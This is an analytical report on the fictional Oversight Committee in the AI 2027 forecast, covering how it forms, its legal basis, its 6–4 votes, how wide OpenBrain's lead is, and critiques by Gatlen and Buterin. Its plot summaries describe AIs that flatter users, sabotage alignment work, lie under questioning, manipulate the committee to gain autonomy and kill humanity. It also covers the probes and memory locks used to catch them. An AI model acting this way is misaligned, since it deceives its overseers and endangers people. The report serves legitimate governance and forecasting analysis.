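# Small oversight committees in control of superintelligence: AI 2027 and other AGI scenarios

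## AI 2027 and the committee's place in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company month by month as it hands its research over to its own AI systems and ends up with a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The company is called OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

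In AI 2027, the White House sets up an "Oversight Committee" of company leaders and government officials in October 2027 to jointly manage OpenBrain. The committee takes up a small share of the text, but in one of the two endings it commands the superintelligence. The AI Futures Project draws one of its eight takeaways from that outcome: "An actor with total control over ASIs [artificial superintelligences] could seize total power."

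### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

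One reason to take the group seriously is an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. By the group's own assessment, it got many things wrong but correctly anticipated AI models that reason in written steps, giving models more computing time to answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. This is a record of only one earlier forecast, and only one of those four correct predictions, the export controls, concerned what a government would do, while the committee forecast is about governments and companies.

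The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. Starting from the present, they wrote what they thought would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. According to the preface, the drafts drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations in which participants act as officials, executives or AIs and make decisions turn by turn. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work.

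AI 2027 describes its forecast as less certain from 2027 onward. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research itself and the effects compound, and AI 2027 gives a plausible range for the year's progress of up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. The committee first meets in October 2027, well into this less certain period, and there is no trend to extrapolate for how a White House would respond to a frightening leak. The committee's role in the scenario is presumably based on role-play, expert comment and the authors' judgement.

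In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He said vague claims are more likely to come true, but working through specifics is useful even when a particular one is unlikely. The scenario is therefore better judged on its general claim, that a decision about superintelligence could fall to a handful of people whom almost nobody outside can check, than on the exact vote count or month.

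### Superintelligence, alignment and the Spec

AI 2027 uses four milestones to pace its story, and superintelligence is the last. The dates below are from the ending in which OpenBrain does not slow down. In the other ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
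| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

Alignment is the degree to which an AI has the goals and principles its developers intended. OpenBrain sets out the goals, rules and chain of command for its AIs in a model specification, or Spec. Real companies have such documents too. OpenAI has a Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution. The first Spec in the story combines a few broad aims, such as helping the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts.

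Writing the Spec is easier than finding out whether a model has adopted it. A modern AI learns its behaviour from huge amounts of data, and then from training that rewards some outputs over others, rather than being programmed line by line. OpenBrain can train a model on the Spec and watch what it does afterwards, but it cannot look inside the model to confirm that it holds those principles. A model that behaves well may have adopted them, or it may only have learned what its examiners can check.

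AI 2027 builds its plot on that gap. Most of the training for Agent-4, the OpenBrain model that causes the trouble, rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but it works only where the trainers can tell a true claim from one that looks true. Agent-4 therefore develops a drive to succeed and to push AI research forward, and it treats the Spec roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. Its predecessor, Agent-3, was already misaligned in that it told people what they wanted to hear, but unlike Agent-4, it did not plot against anyone. The AI Futures Project offers this as one specific hypothesis and concedes that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would develop.

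Even if alignment succeeded completely, an AI that faithfully follows human orders would still have to follow particular people's orders, and the Spec in AI 2027 is vague about whose. Because of this vagueness, a committee comes to matter as much as the technology.

### The plot up to the vote

OpenBrain bets on using AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its models let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. By January 2027 the speed-up is threefold, and by September it is fiftyfold, or about a year of progress every week. By then 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human thinking speed, and OpenBrain's human researchers can barely follow their work. Chinese spies stole an earlier model in February 2027, and China's leading project, called DeepCent in the scenario, is two months behind.

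Then the safety team notices two odd things. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. And probes, tools that give a crude reading of a model's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover where the work gives no reason for them. Either result alone could be an ordinary quirk of AI systems, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could hand China the lead.

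In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public turns against the company, Congress sends subpoenas, and foreign allies discover that they have only seen obsolete models. The White House worries that the AI is misaligned, that a private company has become too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. It expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee.

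The worried researchers tell the new committee that the whole project now depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that nobody has proved anything and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of more safety training, better monitoring, and work at almost full speed. The story splits into two versions when the committee votes.

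### Two endings, neither of them a recommendation

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 shows the committee whatever evidence will win it more autonomy, until AIs run much of the economy and the military. Once factories have built enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon.

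In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down, and researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and rebuild from a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. The superintelligence that follows in 2028 obeys the committee and brings great wealth and a settlement with China. The committee keeps the hard power, and eventually it must either give up that power or use it to subvert or end democracy.

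The authors leave open which of those it does. Some readers have taken the slowdown ending as bleaker. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the group's later work, write that AI 2027 ended in human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The claim about power goes further than the full text, in which the AI Futures Project calls both outcomes plausible and sketches a route by which control passes from the committee to Congress and perhaps back to the public. However, the authors' own short summary is labelled "OpenBrain Committee takeover", which gives the harsher reading some support.

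The race ending of AI 2027 was written first and follows the course its authors found most plausible. The slowdown ending starts from the same vote and follows the course they thought most likely to leave humans in control, given the misalignment and concentration of power already present at that point. The committee's rule over a superintelligence is thus a guess about how things would go if humans kept control, and it does not include an estimate of how likely that is.

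AI 2027 doesn't endorse this outcome either. It states at the start that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy, and it repeats the warning at the branch point and at the close. It supports the committee's decision to slow down but rejects many of the actions in both endings, and it says the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers could solve alignment. It describes that ending as muddling through, with help from luck and from "virtuous people winning power struggles". Where the committee behaves decently, then, its decency is partly an assumption made to produce a hopeful ending. AI 2027 adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this outcome, but this is its own interpretation, and the companies have not announced such an aim. The same group behind AI 2027 made its recommendations later,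 in its July 2026 scenario AI 2040.

### Who read it

AI 2027 reached well beyond the usual readers of AI forecasts. Axios' *First look*, a July 2026 article about the sequel, reports that Vice President JD Vance read it and that it made waves among AI researchers and in the media. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article relaying the Guardian's account, says only that Vance "appeared" to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, when he spoke about the AI arms race between the United States and China. Neither article reports any view of his on the committee. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read the scenario, but they give no source. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, recommends it on the scenario's website as a way to notice important questions, while remarking that nobody has a crystal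 ball.

Better evidence of AI 2027's influence comes from a critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he complains that the big technology podcasts embraced the scenario with very little dissent and would not let him reply, and that many of its talking points have turned up in Washington. He has called it a work of fiction, and he thinks it helps AI companies raise money by presenting superintelligence as imminent.

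### The date in the title

Marcus's headline refers to the authors' forecasts, which have moved several times. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind. Their medians, the dates by which each author gave even odds, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030.

The group at first moved its forecast dates later. Around the turn of 2026, it expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Guardian report that Antena 3 relayed. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace the story predicted. A July 2026 note raised the figure to about 75%.

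By then the forecasts had started moving earlier rather than later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates slightly further in August.

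The newest revision is much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November 2026 that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the second milestone in the table, in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

The change depends heavily on one estimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the story's schedule. However, METR would not be surprised by any rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and a rate near the bottom of that range would shrink or erase the lead. The authors say they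 posted in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. The finding does not contradict the 75% grade from July, because that grade compares a broad set of measured quantities with the story, while the November figure concerns how much AI speeds up AI research.

In the story, OpenBrain reaches the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, and the White House creates the committee two months later.

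## How the committee is formed, who sits on it and how it votes

In AI 2027, the White House has known about OpenBrain's unreleased models for months by October 2027, and has already passed up one chance to take over the company. In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's research, to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. One cabinet official suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but others think that premature, and a staffer drafts a memo setting out the President's options. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who argue that nationalisation would destroy what makes OpenBrain valuable. He only adds security requirements to the company's contract with the Department of Defense.

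In AI 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department later becomes the committee's legal basis. The department starts buying cyber work, data analysis and research from OpenBrain on a significant scale in late 2026. By May 2027, the contract also requires anyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get theirs quickly, but some people sympathetic to AI safety lose their roles or their jobs because they might blow the whistle. This leaves even fewer people who could warn the committee in October. In January, only ten of the 200 OpenBrain staff who knew the full capabilities of its best model worked on alignment.

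In August, officials prepare for several emergencies. If China threatens the American lead, they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. None of these plans involves running OpenBrain jointly, so the committee looks improvised.

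In response to the leaked memo, the White House amends the 2026 contract to create a joint management committee made up of OpenBrain's leadership and several government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by the company's employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

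The employees' success is a bit odd, because by October 2027 Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and most of the humans there have had little to add since June. In the real precedent, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. But OpenAI could not have run without those people. Perhaps OpenBrain's employees succeed because the White House fears the publicity or another leak. The chief executive keeps the job and goes on to shape the committee's first decision.

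The committee also depends on OpenBrain catching its AI. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming, in which case there would be no memo to leak. The White House would still worry about a private company's power and about lost jobs, but it was already getting nervous before the leak and had stopped short of taking a share in running the company. A real government might well form such a committee later than in the story, or never.

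### The members

AI 2027 describes two versions of the committee, and only the first appears in both endings.

| | October 2027 | November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appears in | Both endings | Slowdown ending only |
| Company side | OpenBrain's leadership | Five to ten tech executives, from OpenBrain and its merged competitors |
| Government side | "Several" government employees | Five to ten officials |
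| The President | Not named as a member | A member, who also oversees the new leadership structure |
| Legal basis | Amended defence contract | The same contract, plus a merger under the DPA |

The committee grows as a result of the vote to slow down. OpenBrain has spent October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, and it needs a way to protect its lead over DeepCent. The President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. They agree to soft nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

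The President then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain.

Adding these executives probably makes the committee more cautious about OpenBrain's claims. In October, everyone on the company side had worked with Agent-4 and trusted it, but in November some of the votes belong to people who had been calling OpenBrain careless. However, the merger also removes them as outside critics. In July, the trailing companies had lobbied for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. Once their leaders join the committee, no large American AI company remains outside it with both the expertise and the motive to object.

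AI 2027 doesn't name the government members. The most likely candidates are officials who already know about the models. In January 2027 that group consisted of 50 people, all from the executive branch: fifteen from the White House, five from the AI Safety Institute, and ten each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

No statute establishes the committee, the Senate does not confirm appointments to it, and neither Congress nor the courts have a seat on it. AI 2027 does not specify terms of office, a procedure for removing members or a rule for breaking ties. The officials presumably serve for as long as the President wants them to.

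Congress tries to get involved by subpoenaing officials, executives and the alignment team. AI 2027 explains in its footnotes that OpenBrain has little to fear from Congress or the courts because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. That explanation applies to February 2027, when few people knew about Agent-2. It is less convincing in October, after the New York Times has reported on Agent-4, although the point about slowness gets stronger as OpenBrain's research speeds up.

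Congress can create an AI committee before a crisis. The annual defence law enacted in December 2025 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. That committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It must develop policies for adopting AI and study where the technology and its risks are heading, which is far less than managing a company. But unlike the Oversight Committee, it has a basis in statute and a deadline for reporting its findings to legislators.

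### What a defence contract can do

The agreement behind the October committee is an "other transaction", a type of deal that lets a federal agency skip most of the usual procurement rules. The Department of Defense uses such deals mainly for research and prototypes. The one in AI 2027 carries a DX rating, the highest priority rating for defence orders, which requires a supplier to put the government's work ahead of other customers'. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors chose this type of deal to make the scenario concrete, and say they are "not at all confident" that it is the most likely way to finance the collaboration.

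Two parties can agree by contract to form a committee, so the October step seems legally possible, but it's less clear how much power the committee would have. Officials get a say in OpenBrain's management through a contract amendment that OpenBrain signs. If its executives later ignored a committee vote, the government's ordinary remedies would be to stop paying, end the agreement or sue, and none of those would switch off Agent-4 quickly. OpenBrain's board of directors would presumably have to approve the amendment too, yet it plays no part in the episode.

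The government has more leverage over OpenBrain outside the contract than through it. OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because the executive branch is more or less the only actor that could stop the company. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state legislation and perhaps slowing down competitors. So the committee's votes count in October largely because OpenBrain does not want to fall out with the President. If he stopped caring about the committee, the contract alone would probably not make OpenBrain obey the committee.

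### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is stronger because it can compel companies that haven't agreed to anything. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III funds new production capacity. Neither title provides for closing down a company's research programme or merging it into a competitor. The best legal argument for the November merger would probably be that computing power is a service or facility, so the President may allocate it to OpenBrain.

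The best-known court case on this kind of action arose in 1952, when President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting war production. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The DPA then included a power to requisition property, but Truman's government had not relied on it because it found the procedure too slow, and Congress let the power lapse in 1953. A President who wanted to seize data centres in 2027 would have less statutory support than Truman could have claimed.

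Much lighter uses of the Act on AI have been proposed or tried, and one has already met an objection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* recommends invoking Title I to speed up production of critical data-centre components. President Biden's executive order on AI used the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 118th Congress (2023–24), a member complained that the order invoked the Act's emergency powers although Congress had not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. One politician's complaint doesn't settle what the law permits, but if a reporting requirement can provoke it, an order that closes five companies' AI projects would certainly meet opposition.

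In AI 2027, officials draw up the DPA plan in August. According to a footnote, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and the government might win their cooperation by including them. The November merger follows this approach. The chief executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power, though they could have held out for enormous sums. AI 2027 says this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible.

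That is a lot to expect of five companies within a few weeks. I think it is among the least convincing steps in the story, partly because people other than the chief executives could sue.

Shareholders could object to a token price for their company's most valuable asset, and state attorneys general could challenge a merger of six competitors. A single chief executive could delay the merger by holding out for more money. The plan depends on none of them doing so, at a point in the story when a week of delay means losing a year of research.

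### The two 6–4 votes

The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Unless someone abstained, the October committee therefore has ten voting members, and two of them changing sides would produce the other ending.

Both groups that brief the members before the vote come from inside the project. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both unlikely.

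In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Members on both sides also have reputations to protect. The executives chose to rely on Agent-4, so voting to stop using it would mean admitting a serious mistake. The officials have just told the public that OpenBrain is under proper oversight. Announcing soon afterwards that the company's main AI may be plotting against it would be awkward, although being wrong about that would be worse.

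Reluctant members can vote for the chief executive's compromise without feeling reckless. In the race ending, the committee adopts roughly this policy, which in practice means a modified Spec and a bit of retraining with a new technique.

Even in the slowdown ending, the worried researchers don't get what they asked for at first. The faction that wants to go faster is still strong, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running. But it locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples the project's expertise. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after these researchers question isolated copies about its past research and catch them telling contradictory lies. The slowdown vote matters because it gives the project time to collect evidence, which a committee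 that demanded proof before slowing down would never have obtained.

The AI Futures Project attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' fears of misalignment. But the leak and the public backlash come before the scenario splits into its two endings, so the committee faces the same pressure in the race ending. It also has the same evidence in both endings, but two members weigh it differently. AI 2027 doesn't identify those members or explain what changes their minds.

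### How much the count depends on independence

AI 2027 reports a 6–4 vote but gives no probability for it. A simple model can show how sensitive such a vote would be to members' leanings. The model assumes that ten members decide independently and that each has the same chance of favouring a slowdown. The results below are this report's own calculations and do not come from AI 2027.

| Chance that each member favours slowing | At least six favour it | Five–five tie | At most four favour it |
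| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 17% |

A modest change in the members' leanings has a large effect on the outcome. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, the committee ties a quarter of the time. OpenBrain is already using Agent-4, so without a rule for ties, it would probably keep using it after a deadlock.

But the members of this committee would not decide independently, because they all hear the same briefings. Suppose a strong presentation by the worried researchers gives every member an 80% chance of favouring a slowdown, a weak one gives every member a 20% chance, and the two are equally likely. Each member's overall chance is still 50%, but the committee votes to slow down 97% of the time after the strong presentation and less than 1% of the time after the weak one. Ten votes then contain little more information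 than one, and whoever controls the briefing has most of the influence. A 6–4 split in either direction happens in only 9% of cases, compared with 41% when members decide independently. The close votes in AI 2027 therefore make more sense if the members belong to factions that react differently to the same briefing.

A common boss has a similar effect. Suppose five of the ten members are officials who vote as the President wishes, while the other five are executives who each toss a coin. If the President wants to slow down, he needs only one executive to join him, and he gets at least one 97% of the time. If he wants to continue, the other side can reach at most five votes, which is not a majority, so he nearly decides the matter alone. The chief executive may have the same kind of influence over colleagues whose careers depend on OpenBrain. If six executives voted to continue and four officials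 voted to slow down, the result would match the 6–4 vote in AI 2027, though AI 2027 gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

After October, some of the largest decisions don't go to a vote. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods. In the slowdown ending, the President consults the committee in February 2028 about how to deal with China, then chooses to pursue outright victory. In March, however, the committee decides collectively that both major parties should get equal access to its AI's campaign advice. It seems to decide some matters and only advise the President on others, and AI 2027 gives no rule for telling them apart.

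### What the tabletop exercises can support

The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 are the nearest thing it has to evidence about how people would behave on the committee. The AI Futures Project says that running them forced the team to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI takeover. AI 2027 doesn't report how often players formed a committee, how often they voted to slow down, or how often a President overruled the others, so readers can't treat the 6–4 votes in the story as averages from the games.

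Even a published tally would leave a lot of uncertainty. If players had slowed down in ten of 25 games, for example, the true rate for similar games could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 60% from sampling error alone. Players in a role-play also know that the session is about dangerous AI, and none of them will lose a company or an election over their choice, which could push the result in either direction.

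Exercises are better at finding moves that nobody had thought of, but they can miss some too. When a reader suggested other ways a slowdown might meet resistance, a member of the team agreed that they were plausible but said that none had come up in its wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. So if a move didn't come up in the games, that is weak evidence that real executives, officials or AIs would not try it.

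### Objections to how the government behaves

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* objects to how recklessly the scenario's politicians behave. In November of the race ending, the committee is "jubilant" when Agent-5 offers it a decisive victory over China, a reaction the reviewer calls extremely unrealistic. He argues that great powers are frightened by anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, and that both sides would want to verify what the other could do. He finds the scenario less scary because its bad outcomes depend on irresponsible leaders, and says he would worry more about a story in which everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong.

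This is a good objection to the jubilation. It is weaker against the October vote, on which sensible people could disagree. The reviewer finds it hard to specify what a responsible leader should do, and admits that responsible and irresponsible action can look alike from a distance. The October vote is fairly close to the more frightening story he describes.

He also doubts that governments would know so little for so long. AI companies have to sell products to pay for their research, so he expects the public to see more of what their best models can do. If he is right, the White House and its allies would have more warning than they get in AI 2027, and the government would have less reason to wait for a leak before acting. But more warning doesn't guarantee earlier action, since the President in the story gets a briefing on Agent-2 in February and still holds off.

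AI 2027 doesn't explain how OpenBrain carries out the committee's decision to slow down before Agent-4 can react. The company locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, even though Agent-4 runs its cybersecurity. Such a lock would take planning, coding and testing, and it's hard to see how OpenBrain could hide that work from the system guarding its network.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a follow-up scenario that departs from the slowdown ending at the point where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A reader praised it in a comment for exploring assumptions about Agent-4's resistance and about the US government acting competently. The original committee's competence is also a large assumption, since the committee has to understand a technical dispute, reach a majority and enforce the result within weeks of its creation.

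The merger raises a different suspicion, because it suits OpenBrain so well. The government closes the company's American competitors and sells it their computing power cheaply, though OpenBrain's executives must share control with the people they had been beating. Whether either side would accept these terms depends on how far ahead OpenBrain is. The team generally answers doubts about details by saying that it isn't particularly attached to this scenario and explored many other branches. In the follow-up, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, both only one month behind.

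## Whether one project would lead by enough for one committee to hold control

The Oversight Committee controls superintelligence only if nobody else has anything comparable. If a second American company had an AI as good as OpenBrain's, people who objected to the committee's decisions could turn to that company instead. OpenBrain also has to be far ahead of anyone who might resist the committee, such as foreign governments or the public. They wouldn't need superintelligence to resist if they had AI good enough to defend themselves. AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's lead is large enough in both respects, and readers have disputed both assumptions.

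### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over other American companies matters because its AIs do AI research. A lead that short would not ordinarily give it control. The AI Futures Project measures how much the AIs speed up algorithmic progress, which means better training methods as opposed to more computing power. Its "progress multiplier" is the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with it. As the multiplier rises, a one-month lead amounts to more progress.

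| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | Research contained in a one-month lead, at pre-AI speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Six weeks |
| January 2027 | 3 | Three months |
| June 2027 | 10 | Ten months |
| August 2027 | 25 | About two years |
| September 2027 | 50 | About four years |

The last column is simple arithmetic and assumes that the multiplier stays constant for the whole month.

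The leader's advantage in research can grow even if its lead in calendar time stays the same. Suppose a rival goes through the same stages as OpenBrain, always τ months later. If P(t) is OpenBrain's progress by month t, the gap between them is P(t) − P(t − τ), or roughly the multiplier times τ, so it grows as the multiplier rises.

The advantage could also be brief. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which human researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years of work. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would reach that point in 18 to 37 days. A rival one month behind would reach the same limits a month later, and most of the gap would disappear. Before then, the leader would have to use its advantage to do something lasting, or find a new approach with higher limits. In the race ending, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is nearing the limits of its own design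 in September and finds a substantially different one, which it uses to build Agent-5.

OpenBrain's other advantage is computing power. In August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI computing, DeepCent has 10%, and all American companies together have 70%. The November merger raises OpenBrain's share to 50%. The AI Futures Project leaves the American companies' remaining 20% out of the merger because it sits in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure.

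After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. By late 2027, AIs do all the research on both sides, so the side with more chips should win. Before that, brilliant human researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model as an example.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain still wins, but slowly. It loses its lead when it decides to slow down, and in December its AIs and DeepCent's are similarly capable. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, partly because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% at first and later by 40%. The committee therefore never gets far enough ahead to ignore China and eventually has to settle with it.

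The committee has no domestic competitors because the President merges the American companies, and he does so because China is close behind. If DeepCent had been two years behind, he would have had much less reason to merge them. A close race between countries can therefore make it more likely that one committee controls all the leading AI in one of those countries.

### Whether the American companies would stay level

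In a forum response to AI 2027, Gatlen expects several American companies to remain serious competitors even if AI progress becomes very fast. Competitors can use OpenBrain's released models and may get hold of its papers or hire its staff. Top researchers are scarce, so no company can get a much larger team just by spending more. Google, Meta and xAI also have enough political influence to deter the government from favouring one company or merging them all.

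Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, had already answered this kind of criticism in a passage that Gatlen quotes. He wrote that most industries have a technological leader, and that in an intelligence explosion "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities". This is the arithmetic in the table above. It explains why a company three months behind would have much weaker AI, but not why the runner-up would be three months behind rather than one week.

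Gatlen replies that AI 2027 doesn't apply the principle consistently. DeepCent stays within two or three months of OpenBrain through most of 2027, while the American competitors stop playing a significant part. Espionage explains part of this, because China steals Agent-2 and has a spy inside OpenBrain until August. But as late as May 2027, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. It would be strange for those secrets to reach China but not OpenBrain's American competitors.

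Some of Gatlen's reasons weaken as the story goes on. A shortage of researchers can't keep companies at a similar level once AIs do the research, and by June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff have nothing useful to add. Released models help competitors only if OpenBrain releases good ones, and it keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. The political argument is stronger, since the merger depends on five companies giving up valuable projects without resisting.

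The AI Futures Project has since moved somewhat towards this view. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and predicts that this will continue through 2027.

### Buterin's objection: the defenders have AI too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's own infographic, which shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

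He applies this first to the bioweapon that kills humanity in the race ending. He estimates that better air might cut the transmission of a disease fourfold, telling infected people immediately so that they can isolate might cut it threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together that is an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

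One measles case typically infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut brings the top of that range down to one, the point below which an outbreak shrinks. That leaves no margin for a pathogen that a superintelligence has designed to spread more easily. The measures also achieve the full 18-fold cut only if each works regardless of the others. Infected people can isolate quickly only if a test recognises the pathogen, which is why Buterin emphasises sequencing unfamiliar viruses in real time.

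His argument doesn't require the defence to succeed completely, though. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. AI 2027 gives this argument some support, because the AI in its race ending cares so much about succeeding reliably that it waits unusually long to strike.

These defences would also require that the leading AI not control all local police and security forces, not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. Buterin expects defenders to win against hacking in the long run. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find many bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before they release the software. His evidence is fairly weak. He relies on a trend line for software bugs that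 he got from an AI research tool, and he says he is more optimistic than most experts.

As a defence against persuasion, he proposes that people have their own AI to analyse what a more capable AI tells them. In a short crisis, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have one.

I think the argument works if defenders have a good AI that the leader doesn't control. They don't in the race ending, where the second-strongest AI belongs to DeepCent and makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans on both sides. In the slowdown ending, the merger closes the five American projects that might have supplied an alternative. Ordinary consumers have no access to the most powerful models, and the committee decides how much help each political party gets from its AI, so citizens who wanted an AI to defend against the committee would have to get it from the committee.

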